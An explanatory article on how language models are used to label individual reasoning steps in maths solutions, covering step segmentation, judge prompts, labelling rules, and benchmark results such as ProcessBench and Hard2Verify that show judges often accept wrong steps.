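# AI models as labellers of reasoning steps, and the biases they bring into training and evaluation

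## What a reasoning step is, and why its label matters

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given a mathematics problem, it usually writes its working before its answer, because models get more problems right that way. Anyone who trains such a model, or wants to know how well it reasons, has to mark what it writes. The easier way is to compare the final answer with a known answer. The other way is to judge each piece of the working, called a step, and give it a step label, usually "correct" or "incorrect".

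In the first large experiments, people labelled the steps. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so language models now do much of it, and they make mistakes of their own.

### Cutting a solution into steps

A step is one segment of a written solution, usually a paragraph, that a labeller judges on its own. Researchers commonly split solutions at double line breaks, as Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2025) did in *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping* with the long working of recent reasoning models. The boundaries between steps therefore depend mostly on how a model formats its text. This caused problems for Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *PROCESSBENCH*, when they built a test from 3,400 model-written solutions. Some solutions were broken into fragments too short to judge, and others packed several inferences into one paragraph. The researchers used another language model to move the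 line breaks without changing the words, so a model influenced the labels before any person judged a step.

One of their cases shows what a label looks like. The problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model's first paragraph correctly states that cosine repeats every 360°, and the second subtracts 360° to get 208°. The third claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and the fourth uses this to get 28°. The correct answer is 152°. The human label is a single number identifying the third paragraph.

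The fourth paragraph is hard to label because it validly applies a true fact about cosines to a quantity that is already wrong. Zheng and colleagues regard the correctness of such steps as ambiguous, and ask only for the earliest error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later test built on olympiad problems, uses a stricter rule: anything derived from a mistake is itself a mistake, and a true claim without adequate support gets no credit. Two careful labellers following different instructions can therefore give the same paragraph opposite labels.

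### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. In the notation of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and a process reward is a sum with one term for every step. Checking an answer takes almost no effort when the correct answer is known. But a reward of 0 for a twelve-paragraph solution doesn't show which paragraph went wrong, so the training procedure has to work that out from many examples.

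Checking only the final answer can also pass a solution whose steps are wrong. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes several such solutions from a model trained on final answers. In one problem, Sam aims to sell 120 crates of bread in a week and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. That makes 65 crates, so he falls short by 55. The model mistakenly adds the four numbers up to 55 and subtracts to get 120 − 55 = 65. It then treats this 65 as the number of crates sold, rather than the shortfall, and subtracts again to get 120 − 65 = 55. Because the two errors cancel, an answer check passes the solution, and training on that result rewards both mistakes along with the answer.

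### The early comparisons

Two experiments tested how much this matters in practice, though their models are now several generations old. In the first, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained two models on grade-school word problems, one to reach right answers by any working and the other to imitate human-written solutions line by line. The two got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among the solutions with right answers, however, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, against 11.4% of the second's. These last two figures are uncertain. Each solution had two raters, and if a solution counts as flawed only when both found an error, the first model's figure drops to 7.9%; if one rater is enough, it rises to 31.7%.

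They also trained verifiers, which are models that score steps. A verifier that learns from step labels is usually called a process reward model, or PRM. They trained one verifier on human step labels and another on final answers only. Each then picked the best of 96 solutions that the imitation-trained model had produced for each problem. The share of right answers with a flawed step fell to 3.5% with the first verifier and 4.4% with the second, so the one trained without step labels did almost as well. Its scores matched the human step labels more often (85%) than they matched the final-answer labels it had been trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suggest that this is because recognising a sound step is easier for a model than computing the answer. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to good answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from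 Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately relies on a similar effect. In its method, a model judges every step and the whole solution, is rewarded only for its verdict on the whole solution, and is then used to label steps.

The second experiment came from OpenAI and first circulated in 2023. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) used MATH, a collection of harder, competition-style problems, and OpenAI paid for far more human labels. The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but that their current verifier rated highly, because the verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

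They then sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and compared three ways of picking one. The verifier trained on step labels picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, the verifier trained on final answers for 72.4%, and a majority vote among the answers for 69.6%.

Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their main comparison is not like for like, because their outcome-trained verifier learned from a different and much larger set of solutions. Repeating the human labelling under matched conditions was too expensive, so they used their large verifier as the labeller and trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions. Step labels produced better verifiers than outcome labels at every amount of data. The result is persuasive within its limits, but it means that the paper's best-controlled evidence for step labels rests on labels from a model. The score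 also measures how often the final answer is right, not whether the solution is sound, and the experiment did not change the model that wrote the solutions.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the small difference in final answers in the first experiment, and the clear one in the second, to the amount of supervision. In their data, a little process supervision works about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision does better as the number of labels grows. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible solutions, reinforcement learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from steps by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. They conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. That seems a fair reading of the theorem,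 but a polynomial factor can still mean a great deal more data when a solution has hundreds of steps.

### What the labels are for

The experiments above used step labels to train a verifier, then used the verifier to choose among finished solutions. This method, called best-of-N, samples N solutions and keeps the one that scores highest. In the version by Lightman and colleagues, the verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60. If one of the ten drops to 0.2, the score falls to about 0.13, so a single low estimate can keep a solution from being chosen, even if the step is correct.

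Step labels can also act as a reward for the solver model, which is the model that writes the solutions and is being trained (papers on reinforcement learning call it the policy). Uesato and colleagues had their solver model propose 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one that the verifier scored highest, and trained the solver model on the resulting solutions. Step labels are not the main source of reward in mathematics and programming today. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes checking answers and running code as the most direct sources of reward at scale. When a task has no short answer to check, as with a proof, something has to judge the working.

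Finally, researchers use step labels to test how well models reason. Pandit and colleagues collected solutions from three leading models of 2025 to recent olympiad problems, most of which have no short final answer. More than half of the steps by Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. Even when a problem has an answer key, scoring by it counts every solution like the one about Sam's bread as a success, and such solutions become more common as problems get harder.

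### The price of a human label

Labelling steps requires people who can follow the mathematics, and fewer people can do this than one might expect, even for school problems. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates and kept 21, then discarded the work of four of those. Checking the final answer can't reveal unsound working in a solution that gets the answer right. On such solutions, their raters agreed 87% of the time about whether the working was sound, but most of it was sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

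Harder problems need annotators with scarcer expertise. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, who still hesitated over olympiad solutions until they received reference solutions to compare. A solution was kept only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on it, and about 30% were discarded. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a similar test for science and logic, the discard rate was around 15%. For Pandit and colleagues, labelling 1,860 steps took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step, including several rounds of review. At that pace, PRM800K would have taken more than 200,000 hours, though its problems are much easier and its labellers no doubt worked much faster.

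Judging whole proofs instead of steps saves some effort, but *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, still took 48 experts with doctoral-level training more than 1,000 hours. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with olympiad backgrounds graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each judge errs about 5% of the time if their errors are independent. Automatic labels are usually checked against human labels, so errors in the human labels affect those checks.

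There is also more text to label now, because reasoning models write thousands of tokens on a hard question and leave in their false starts and corrections. Participants in the user study *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found such text too long and repetitive to remember, and got lost where the model reversed an earlier claim. Belkhiter and colleagues wanted to label what each step was doing rather than whether it was right. They thought GPT-4o-mini was too slow at just over a second a step, though that is far faster than any person.

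So researchers automated the work, some of them reluctantly. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced a proof grader built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because expert grading took too much time and money, but the paper still relied on experts for its main results. Other researchers now build whole training sets without human labels, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes.

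### Where labels come from, and how to score a labeller

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) catalogue dozens of labelling methods, most of which get their labels from a handful of sources. People can read a step and mark it. A judge, meaning a language model prompted to give verdicts on text, does the same at a fraction of the cost. Researchers can also derive step labels indirectly from known final answers, for example by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. For programs, test suites run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. Formal checkers, such as the proof assistant Lean or the logic solver Z3, test inferences mechanically once someone has translated them into a formal language.

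To compare labellers one needs steps whose true status is known, or at least agreed, and two numbers. The acceptance rate is the share of truly correct steps that the labeller marks correct. The catch rate is the share of truly incorrect steps that it marks incorrect. (Statisticians call them the true positive rate and the true negative rate.) A labeller with a high acceptance rate and a low catch rate is lenient. Balanced F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

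balanced F1 = 2 × acceptance rate × catch rate / (acceptance rate + catch rate)

Pandit and colleagues chose the name to distinguish this score from the ordinary F1 score, which uses precision in place of the catch rate. The same formula also works on whole solutions. In tests that ask for the earliest error, a labeller then gets credit for a flawed solution only if it identifies that step, which is much harder than noticing that the solution contains an error.

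Suppose a judge labels 100 steps, of which 80 are correct and 20 are not. It accepts 76 of the 80, an acceptance rate of 95%, and catches 5 of the 20, a catch rate of 25%. It is therefore right on 81 steps, but its balanced F1 is 2 × 0.95 × 0.25 / 1.20, or about 0.40, while a coin toss would get 0.50. A judge that marked every step correct would be right on 80 steps and have a balanced F1 of zero. The skew is realistic, since people marked about 73% of the steps in PRM800K correct.

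## How a model is made to label steps

To get step labels from a judge, researchers collect solutions, split them into steps, prompt the judge with the problem and the steps, turn its reply into labels, and keep the labels that pass some checks. Choices at every stage can change a step's label, even when the judge gets all the mathematics right.

The cos 568° problem from Zheng and colleagues is a convenient test case. They number the solution's paragraphs from 0. Paragraph 0 gives the period of cosine, paragraph 1 reduces the angle to 208°, paragraph 2 uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to get −28°, and paragraph 3 turns this into the wrong answer, 28.

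### Collecting solutions and cutting them into steps

Researchers usually have several solver models write many solutions to the same problems. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen group did this. The group started with about 500,000 problems with known answers and used models of two sizes to generate 6 to 8 solutions to each. In one experiment, a judge model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) labelled 860,000 samples collected this way.

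The choice of solver models determines which mistakes end up in the data. Zheng and colleagues used twelve open models and picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. For *AudioProcessBench*, which covers reasoning about sound recordings, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) chose six solver models for the variety of their reasoning rather than for accuracy. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, wanted labels for single steps only. They found points where a model was unsure how to continue, measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over the next token, and sampled 32 alternative next steps at each. They then removed near-duplicates so that the judge would not label the same step twice.

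Splitting a solution into steps at double line breaks takes no extra work. Researchers who control the solver model's prompt can also ask for steps directly. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on solutions to hard physics questions and required numbered steps with one logical operation in each.

Otherwise a second model has to redraw the step boundaries. Zheng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for this. It changed the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and they dropped any solution whose final answer changed. Smaller changes could remain, but the human annotators labelled the altered text, so their labels still fit it.

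Zhao and colleagues took more care to preserve the original wording. They instruct the segmenting model, DeepSeek V3.2, to make each step a continuous, exact excerpt from the original, and the steps joined together must reproduce the whole text. A program can check both conditions. They also ask for 5 to 12 steps in most cases and discourage steps shorter than about 80 characters. The segmentation prompt in *SCOPE-RL* (2026) requires the model to keep every repetition, sanity check and hesitation as a separate step, without judging whether any of them is correct. However, the output format calls for a description of "what the model is doing in this exact moment", so a later judge may be marking a paraphrase.

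Step boundaries matter because each label applies to a whole step. Paragraph 2 of the cosine solution states the false rule and applies it to 208°. If a segmenter splits the paragraph between the two, the application becomes a separate step, and someone has to decide whether a valid use of a false rule is an error. If it merges paragraphs 1 and 2, the correct reduction to 208° gets a negative label along with the rule, and the first error moves from index 2 to index 1.

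### Prompting the judge

The template that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used is typical of prompts that ask for written reasoning. It puts the problem and each numbered paragraph between tags. The judge must analyse each paragraph in writing, in order, recalculating where that helps. If it finds an error, it must describe the cause, suggest a correction and skip the remaining paragraphs, since these may depend on the mistake. It finishes with one word, "Correct" or "Incorrect". In a good reply on the cosine solution, the judge would approve the first two paragraphs, reject the third and write nothing about the fourth. The number of the last paragraph analysed then gives the position of the error. This template counts from 1 and Zheng and colleagues' data counts from 0, so the same error is at position 3 here and at index 2 in the data.

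Zheng and colleagues print the reply of one judge, QwQ-32B-Preview, to the cosine solution. It confirms that 568 − 360 = 208. It then checks the false rule against several identities without reaching a conclusion, and substitutes θ = 30°. The rule would make cos 150° equal to cos 30°, but cos 150° is −√3/2 and cos 30° is √3/2. The judge therefore places the earliest error in paragraph 2. A judge that can run code could do the same check by running a program. For open models like this one, Zheng and colleagues sampled eight replies to each solution and took the majority verdict.

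The judge's written reasoning also gives a human reviewer something to check, though it makes each label more expensive. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the judge receives one step at a time and replies to each with only a plus or a minus.

### An index or a list, a step or the whole solution

Pandit and colleagues wrote one prompt for finding the first error and another for labelling every step. With the first, the judge returns the index of the first incorrect step, or −1 if there is none. With the second, it returns a yes or no for each step. The right replies for the cosine solution are "2" and "yes, yes, no, no". A program can work out the index from the list, but not the list from the index. Having to give a verdict on every step also tended to help the stronger judges find the first error, but had mixed results with the weaker ones.

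A judge can read the whole solution at once or only the part up to the step in question. Yeadon and colleagues tried both. In their stepwise version, the judge can't see later steps and is told to assume that earlier ones have already been checked. If it rejects any step, the whole solution is rejected. This method requires one call per step, and the chance of wrongly rejecting a sound solution grows with the number of steps. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, a sound solution of ten steps has a 40% chance of being rejected.

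Hiding the rest of the solution also removes a clue. The cosine of 568° is negative and the cosine of 28° is positive, so the final answer alone shows that something went wrong. Yeadon and colleagues' judges did slightly worse when judging step by step than when they saw the whole solution, but the two versions differ in several ways, so the hidden ending may not be the reason. Anyone who wants to stop a model midway has to judge without the later steps, because they don't exist yet.

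*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge even less to read. The paper defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. A model first identifies the premises of each step. The judge then checks the step alone for calculation errors, and the step with its premises for logical errors. In the cosine solution, paragraph 3 needs only the −28° from paragraph 2, so the judge would not see the rest of the solution.

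The reason is that irrelevant text makes models worse at mathematics problems, and the researchers report better error detection. The drawback is an extra stage that can fail, since a step may look unjustified if the model misses one of its premises. Asking about each pair of steps separately is also slow, because a solution of 4 steps has 6 pairs and one of 20 has 190. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking for all the premises of a step in a single query.

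### With or without the answer

Human annotators often get a reference solution, and a judge can get one too. The reference can mislead either of them, because a problem may have several good solutions. For the cosine problem, a reference might first reduce 568° to 208°, while another solver subtracts 568° from 720° and gets 152° immediately. Pandit and colleagues warned their annotators that the reference was only one valid approach. Their judge prompts include no reference.

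Giving a judge only the final answer is less restrictive than giving it a full solution, but it still changes the judge's task. A judge told that n is 152 can tell that a solution ending in 28 is wrong without reading its steps. Yeadon and colleagues showed judges the same solutions with no answer, with an answer described as unverified, and with an answer described as known to be correct. They also warned the judges that a right answer doesn't make the reasoning sound. Judges given the answer described as correct were much better at flagging solutions with wrong answers. The researchers found no evidence that it made judges better at flagging solutions that reached the right answer through a flawed step.

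In a second test, the researchers told the judge that the solution's own wrong answer was correct, which is like telling it that n is 28. In 98 of the 177 cases where a judge had located the first error exactly without seeing an answer, it now passed the solution. This matters in practice because answer keys contain mistakes. Of the 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

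Zhao and colleagues give their judges the true answer but instruct them to base every label only on the recording, the question and the step. Yeadon and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that such an instruction is enough.

### Labels with more than two values

A judge that can only label steps correct or incorrect has no way to mark a step as true but useless. Suppose the cosine solution contained a second paragraph recalling that cosine repeats every 360°. A judge asked only about correctness should accept it, but someone who wants a solver model to leave out unnecessary steps may not want to reward it.

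Zhang, Shang and colleagues wrote their prompt with this in mind, because they wanted to steer a model towards steps that advance the solution. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, sees the problem, the reasoning so far and one candidate for the next step. It rates two things separately:

- Validity is "valid", "minor issue" or "invalid".
- Local progress is "substantial", "moderate", "minimal" or "harmful".

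The judge derives a label from these. A positive step has at most a minor issue and makes substantial progress. A negative step is invalid, harmful, or clearly repetitive, irrelevant or unproductive. Everything else is neutral. The judge also gives a confidence between 0 and 1 and a justification of two to four sentences, all in JSON, a text format that programs can read.

On the cosine solution, the reduction to 208° should be labelled valid and substantial, hence positive, and the false rule invalid and negative. Paragraph 0 is less clear, because recalling the period of cosine could count as introducing a productive strategy, which is substantial progress, or as a moderate contribution, which makes the step neutral. The repeated paragraph falls between two definitions, since "mostly repetitive" steps make minimal progress, which can be neutral, while "clearly repetitive" ones are negative.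 Finer scales record more detail but often have this problem, because they add boundaries between labels that a judge can apply inconsistently.

Two reviewers with a background in computer science checked 100 positive and 100 negative labels, and both accepted 86.5% of them. That is encouraging, but they saw the judge's label and justification before deciding, and it is easier to agree with a label than to label the step from scratch. The sample also contained no neutral labels, so the check couldn't measure how many good or bad steps the judge had labelled neutral.

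Projects treat neutral labels differently. Zhang, Shang and colleagues left them out. When Zheng and colleagues trained a verifier on PRM800K, they counted its neutral steps as positive.

### Steps that follow an error

Whether paragraph 3 of the cosine solution counts as wrong depends on which labelling rule someone chooses. The five rules below agree on paragraphs 0 to 2. To show how they differ, the table adds two invented paragraphs that might have followed the solution's false rule. One only restates the solution's progress so far, and the other is true but unrelated to the mistake.

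| Source | Rule | Paragraph 3, which gets 28° | "So far, cos n° = cos(−28°)" | "Cosine is positive between 0° and 90°" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Label nothing after the first error | no label | no label | no label |
| *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* | Everything after the first error is wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Pandit and colleagues | A step that derives from an error is wrong | wrong | wrong | correct |
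| Zhao and colleagues | A step is wrong if it uses an error to advance the argument | wrong | correct | correct |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | A sound step with a wrong premise gets its own label | accumulation error | accumulation error | correct |

Pandit and colleagues illustrate their rule with a solution that claims 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Under the rule, the second step is wrong even though 3 + 5 is 8. They took the rule from mathematics competitions, where a proof has to be correct throughout to earn full marks.

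When training a verifier, it seems safest to leave out the steps after the first error. If they all count as wrong, the verifier learns from some true statements that are labelled wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues removed these steps from their rollout labels (labels inferred by finishing a solution many times from each step) because they feared confusing the verifier. However, a twenty-step solution with an error in the second step then yields only two labels. Mukherjee and colleagues' separate category keeps more of the information, if the model has identified the premises correctly.

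Corrections are harder to label, and they are common now that reasoning models leave their false starts in the text. Suppose paragraph 3 had withdrawn the false rule and gone on to find 152. Zhao and colleagues count a step that retracts an earlier error as correct, and Zhang, Shang and colleagues list correcting an error as a form of substantial progress. The rule in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* makes the correction wrong because it comes after an error. Pandit and colleagues' prompt requires a correct step to be consistent with all previous steps. Taken literally, that also rules out the correction, though they can hardly have intended this.

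The choice of rule also affects the share of steps labelled incorrect. In Pandit and colleagues' data, 42% of the steps are incorrect, while in PRM800K people marked about 73% as correct. Harder problems probably account for much of the difference, but the rules also contribute to it. Under Pandit and colleagues' rule, a single early mistake can make most of a solution incorrect. PRM800K's labellers stopped at the first negative step, so each solution could contribute at most one.

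### Missing reasons and harmless mistakes

A step can also be true but unsupported. Suppose the solver had written only "cos 568° = cos 152°, so n = 152". Yeadon and colleagues would accept this step even though the derivation is missing, because under their rules only a false claim is an error. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution, and they leave the annotator to decide whether it does.

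Pandit and colleagues are the strictest about support, but they allow some shortcuts. When a solver writes that a second case follows "by a similar argument", the annotator has to check whether it does. This standard is reasonable for olympiad proofs, where the solver is mainly supposed to supply justification, but it would penalise brevity in a calculation.

The opposite case is a harmless false statement. The solver might state the false rule, notice that it fails, and use cos θ = cos(360° − θ) to reach 152. Yeadon and colleagues would still place the first error at index 2, because they count any false claim, even one that the solver repairs or never needs. Zhao and colleagues' prompt instead tells the model to count a false claim as an error only if a later step relies on it or it appears in the final answer. The prompt calls this the convention of ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues'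 test, but their definition attaches such a condition only to missing justifications.

The difference is large in practice. Of 237 solutions, Yeadon and colleagues found 24 that had a right answer but an error in the reasoning. In 8 of these, the solver corrected the error or abandoned the line of thought containing it, and in 7 the error was in a side remark. Zhao and colleagues' rule would probably pass all 15. Only 2 of the 24 had a serious gap in the argument for the answer. Readers told only that a tenth of the solutions reached the right answer by flawed reasoning would probably assume the errors were more serious.

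Writing the rules down helps, but people still apply them differently. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error and 43% of the time on exactly which step contained the first error. The largest source of disagreement was reasoning in which the solver tries an idea and drops it.

### From the reply to a stored label

A program has to find the verdict in the judge's reply, so researchers specify the reply's format in the prompt. Pandit and colleagues ask for a line that begins with "Verdict:", forbid bold text and code blocks, and add that incorrect formatting will affect the judge's evaluation. Yeadon and colleagues ask for JSON with fields for whether there is an error, the location of the first error, the judge's confidence from 0 to 100, and an explanation. A numerical confidence lets researchers change the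 threshold for an error later without rerunning the judge.

Some replies are still unusable. If a judge answers "yes, yes, no" for the four paragraphs of the cosine solution, one verdict is missing, and the program can't determine which. A judge may also report an error without giving its position. The usual remedies are to ask again or to discard the solution. Some judges fail more often than others. In one of Yeadon and colleagues' conditions, the Anthropic model Fable 5 gave usable verdicts in both versions of the prompt for only 38 of 50 solutions, because some of its replies reached the length limit before giving a verdict. If difficult solutions tend to get longer replies, discarding the solutions with failed replies leaves an easier set. Yeadon and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by comparing conditions only on solutions for which a judge had given valid verdicts in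 each.

Some pipelines add a second judge before storing anything. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus label every step independently, choosing models from different companies to make shared mistakes less likely. When the models' labels differed slightly, two people relabelled the solution and a third settled any disagreement. When they differed a lot, someone first checked whether the solution was worth keeping. When they agreed completely, people checked only a sample of 200 solutions.

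A mistake common to both judges would survive in that last group. Zhao and colleagues report that the two people who checked the sample agreed on where the errors were more than 95% of the time, and take this as a sign that the judges' agreement is reliable. But the figure measures how often the two people agreed with each other, and doesn't directly show how often they agreed with the judges.

Zheng and colleagues' finished entry for the cosine solution contains the problem, the name of the solver model (Qwen2-7B-Instruct), the list of paragraphs, a note that the final answer is wrong, and the label 2. A solution without errors gets the label −1. Keeping the solver model's name lets others check later whether a judge labels some models' text more leniently. The entry has no field for the labelling rule, so anyone combining it with labels from another project has to look up how each project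 treated later steps, missing reasons and harmless mistakes, and whether it counted from 0 or from 1.

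## How accurate the labels are, and the tendency to accept wrong steps

Most judges accept nearly all correct steps but also many wrong ones. The clearest evidence comes from two tests with human labels, ProcessBench (2024) and Hard2Verify (October 2025).

### The two tests

Zheng and colleagues took the problems for ProcessBench from four existing collections. Its 3,400 solutions include 400 for grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each for problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two of which are olympiad-level. Among solutions with right answers, expert labellers found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A judge therefore can't do well on the hardest problems just by solving them and comparing answers.

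Hard2Verify is smaller and harder. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proof-style solutions. They kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total, and used 52 annotators. Each solution was first labelled by one annotator, which took 90 minutes on average, and then went through three rounds of review. The published scores imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are correct throughout, so each correct solution that a judge rejects lowers its acceptance rate on correct solutions by more than two percentage points.

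### How far the experts agree

Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because no three experts agreed on them. These were presumably the hardest to judge, so scores on the rest probably overstate how accurate a judge would be on the full set.

The experts also disagreed about many of the solutions that were kept. On flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first three experts agreed in only 48% of cases. Another 27% needed all five experts, two of whom gave a different answer from the other three. Of all the votes on these flawed solutions, about 79% match the final label, compared with about 92% for correct Omni-MATH solutions. Both figures overstate the experts' accuracy, because their own votes decided the labels and the solutions they disagreed on most were excluded.

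A judge that locates 80% of the first errors on Omni-MATH therefore matches the labels about as often as a single expert did, and the experts had reference solutions. Some of the judge's misses will come from wrong labels, or from solutions for which two answers are defensible. Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong, especially on the olympiad problems.

Pandit and colleagues settled disagreements through review instead of discarding the disputed solutions. This keeps difficult cases in the test, but checking an existing label is a weaker safeguard than having a second person label the solution from scratch. Annotators could also consult language models, so the human labels may not be fully independent of the models under test.

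### Scores from 2024 and 2025

Alibaba's Qwen group used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to label training data. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the model located the first error in 36.6% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and passed 90.9% of the correct ones. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, the figures were 62.8% and 96.9%. The model located errors much less often on the harder problems but passed correct solutions almost as often.

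The flawed solutions that it missed may include some that it rejected while pointing to the wrong step.

Some judges instead rejected many correct solutions. On Omni-MATH, GPT-4o located 45.2% of the first errors but passed only 65.6% of the correct solutions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, passed fewer than 1% of the correct solutions. The best judge of that year was o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which located 74.8% of the first errors and passed 91.7% of the correct solutions.

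Hard2Verify measures leniency more directly, because judges have to label every step. Pandit and colleagues tested 23 prompted models, whose acceptance rates ranged from 84% to 98% and catch rates from 10% to 79%. Good and bad judges therefore differed almost entirely in how many wrong steps they caught. The last column of the table is calculated from the two rates and the numbers of correct and incorrect steps in the test.

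| Judge | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Share of accepted steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 15% |
| o3 | 95% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 97% | 15% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98% | 10% | 40% |

Judges are better at detecting that a solution contains an error than at locating it. GPT-5 flagged at least one step in 94% of the flawed solutions, which was enough to reject them, but it correctly located the first error in only about 68% of the flawed solutions. A judge that reliably rejects bad solutions can therefore still produce many wrong step labels.

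### What GPT-4.1's two averages conceal

Papers often report a judge's accuracy as averages of its acceptance and catch rates, and readers can recover both rates from these averages. In their main results, Pandit and colleagues report each judge's balanced accuracy (the ordinary mean of the two rates) and balanced F1 (their harmonic mean). GPT-4.1's step-level scores are 56.17% and 24.66%.

The sum of the two rates is twice the balanced accuracy. Their product is the balanced F1 times the balanced accuracy, because the harmonic mean of two numbers is their product divided by their ordinary mean. In percentages:

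acceptance rate + catch rate = 2 × 56.17 = 112.34

acceptance rate × catch rate = 24.66 × 56.17 ≈ 1,385

The only two numbers that satisfy both equations are 98.24 and 14.10. Swapping the two rates leaves both averages unchanged, so the equations can't determine which is which. The paper's appendix confirms that 98.24% is the acceptance rate and 14.10% is the catch rate.

The test has 1,080 correct steps and 780 incorrect ones. GPT-4.1 accepts about 1,061 of the correct steps and 670 of the incorrect ones, so about 39% of the 1,731 steps it accepts are wrong. Across the whole test, 42% of the steps are wrong, so GPT-4.1's approval adds almost no evidence that a step is correct.

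Its rejections are much more informative. It marks about 129 steps as incorrect, and 110 of them are. Someone using such a judge to produce training data could put some trust in its negative labels, but would get few of them and miss most of the errors.

### Scores from late 2026

The models in the table above are now old. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) reports scores for newer ones, using the same prompt layout on every test. Its tests include IMO-GradingBench, a set of about 1,000 olympiad proofs with human grades, and LeanPRM-Bench, a set of 200 proofs whose labels come from the proof assistant Lean.

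| Judge | Hard2Verify, whole solutions (balanced accuracy) | ProcessBench, first error (balanced F1) | IMO-GradingBench, whole proofs (balanced accuracy) | LeanPRM-Bench (proofs with every step labelled correctly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 85.4 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 75.3 |

The columns use different metrics, so a model that scores 86 in one and 78 in another didn't necessarily do worse on the second test. The Hard2Verify column can't be compared with the step-level rates given earlier, because it covers only whether the judge accepted or rejected each whole solution. None of these scores separates how often a model accepts correct work from how often it catches errors, so they don't show whether the newer models are still lenient.

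Surprisingly, the scores are about the same as the best earlier ones. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on whole Hard2Verify solutions in 2025, and o1-mini averaged 87.9 on ProcessBench in 2024. Models are unlikely to have become worse at judging while they got so much better at mathematics. The papers use different prompts and reasoning budgets and handle unusable replies differently, and on Hard2Verify, judging a single correct solution differently changes balanced accuracy by more than a point.

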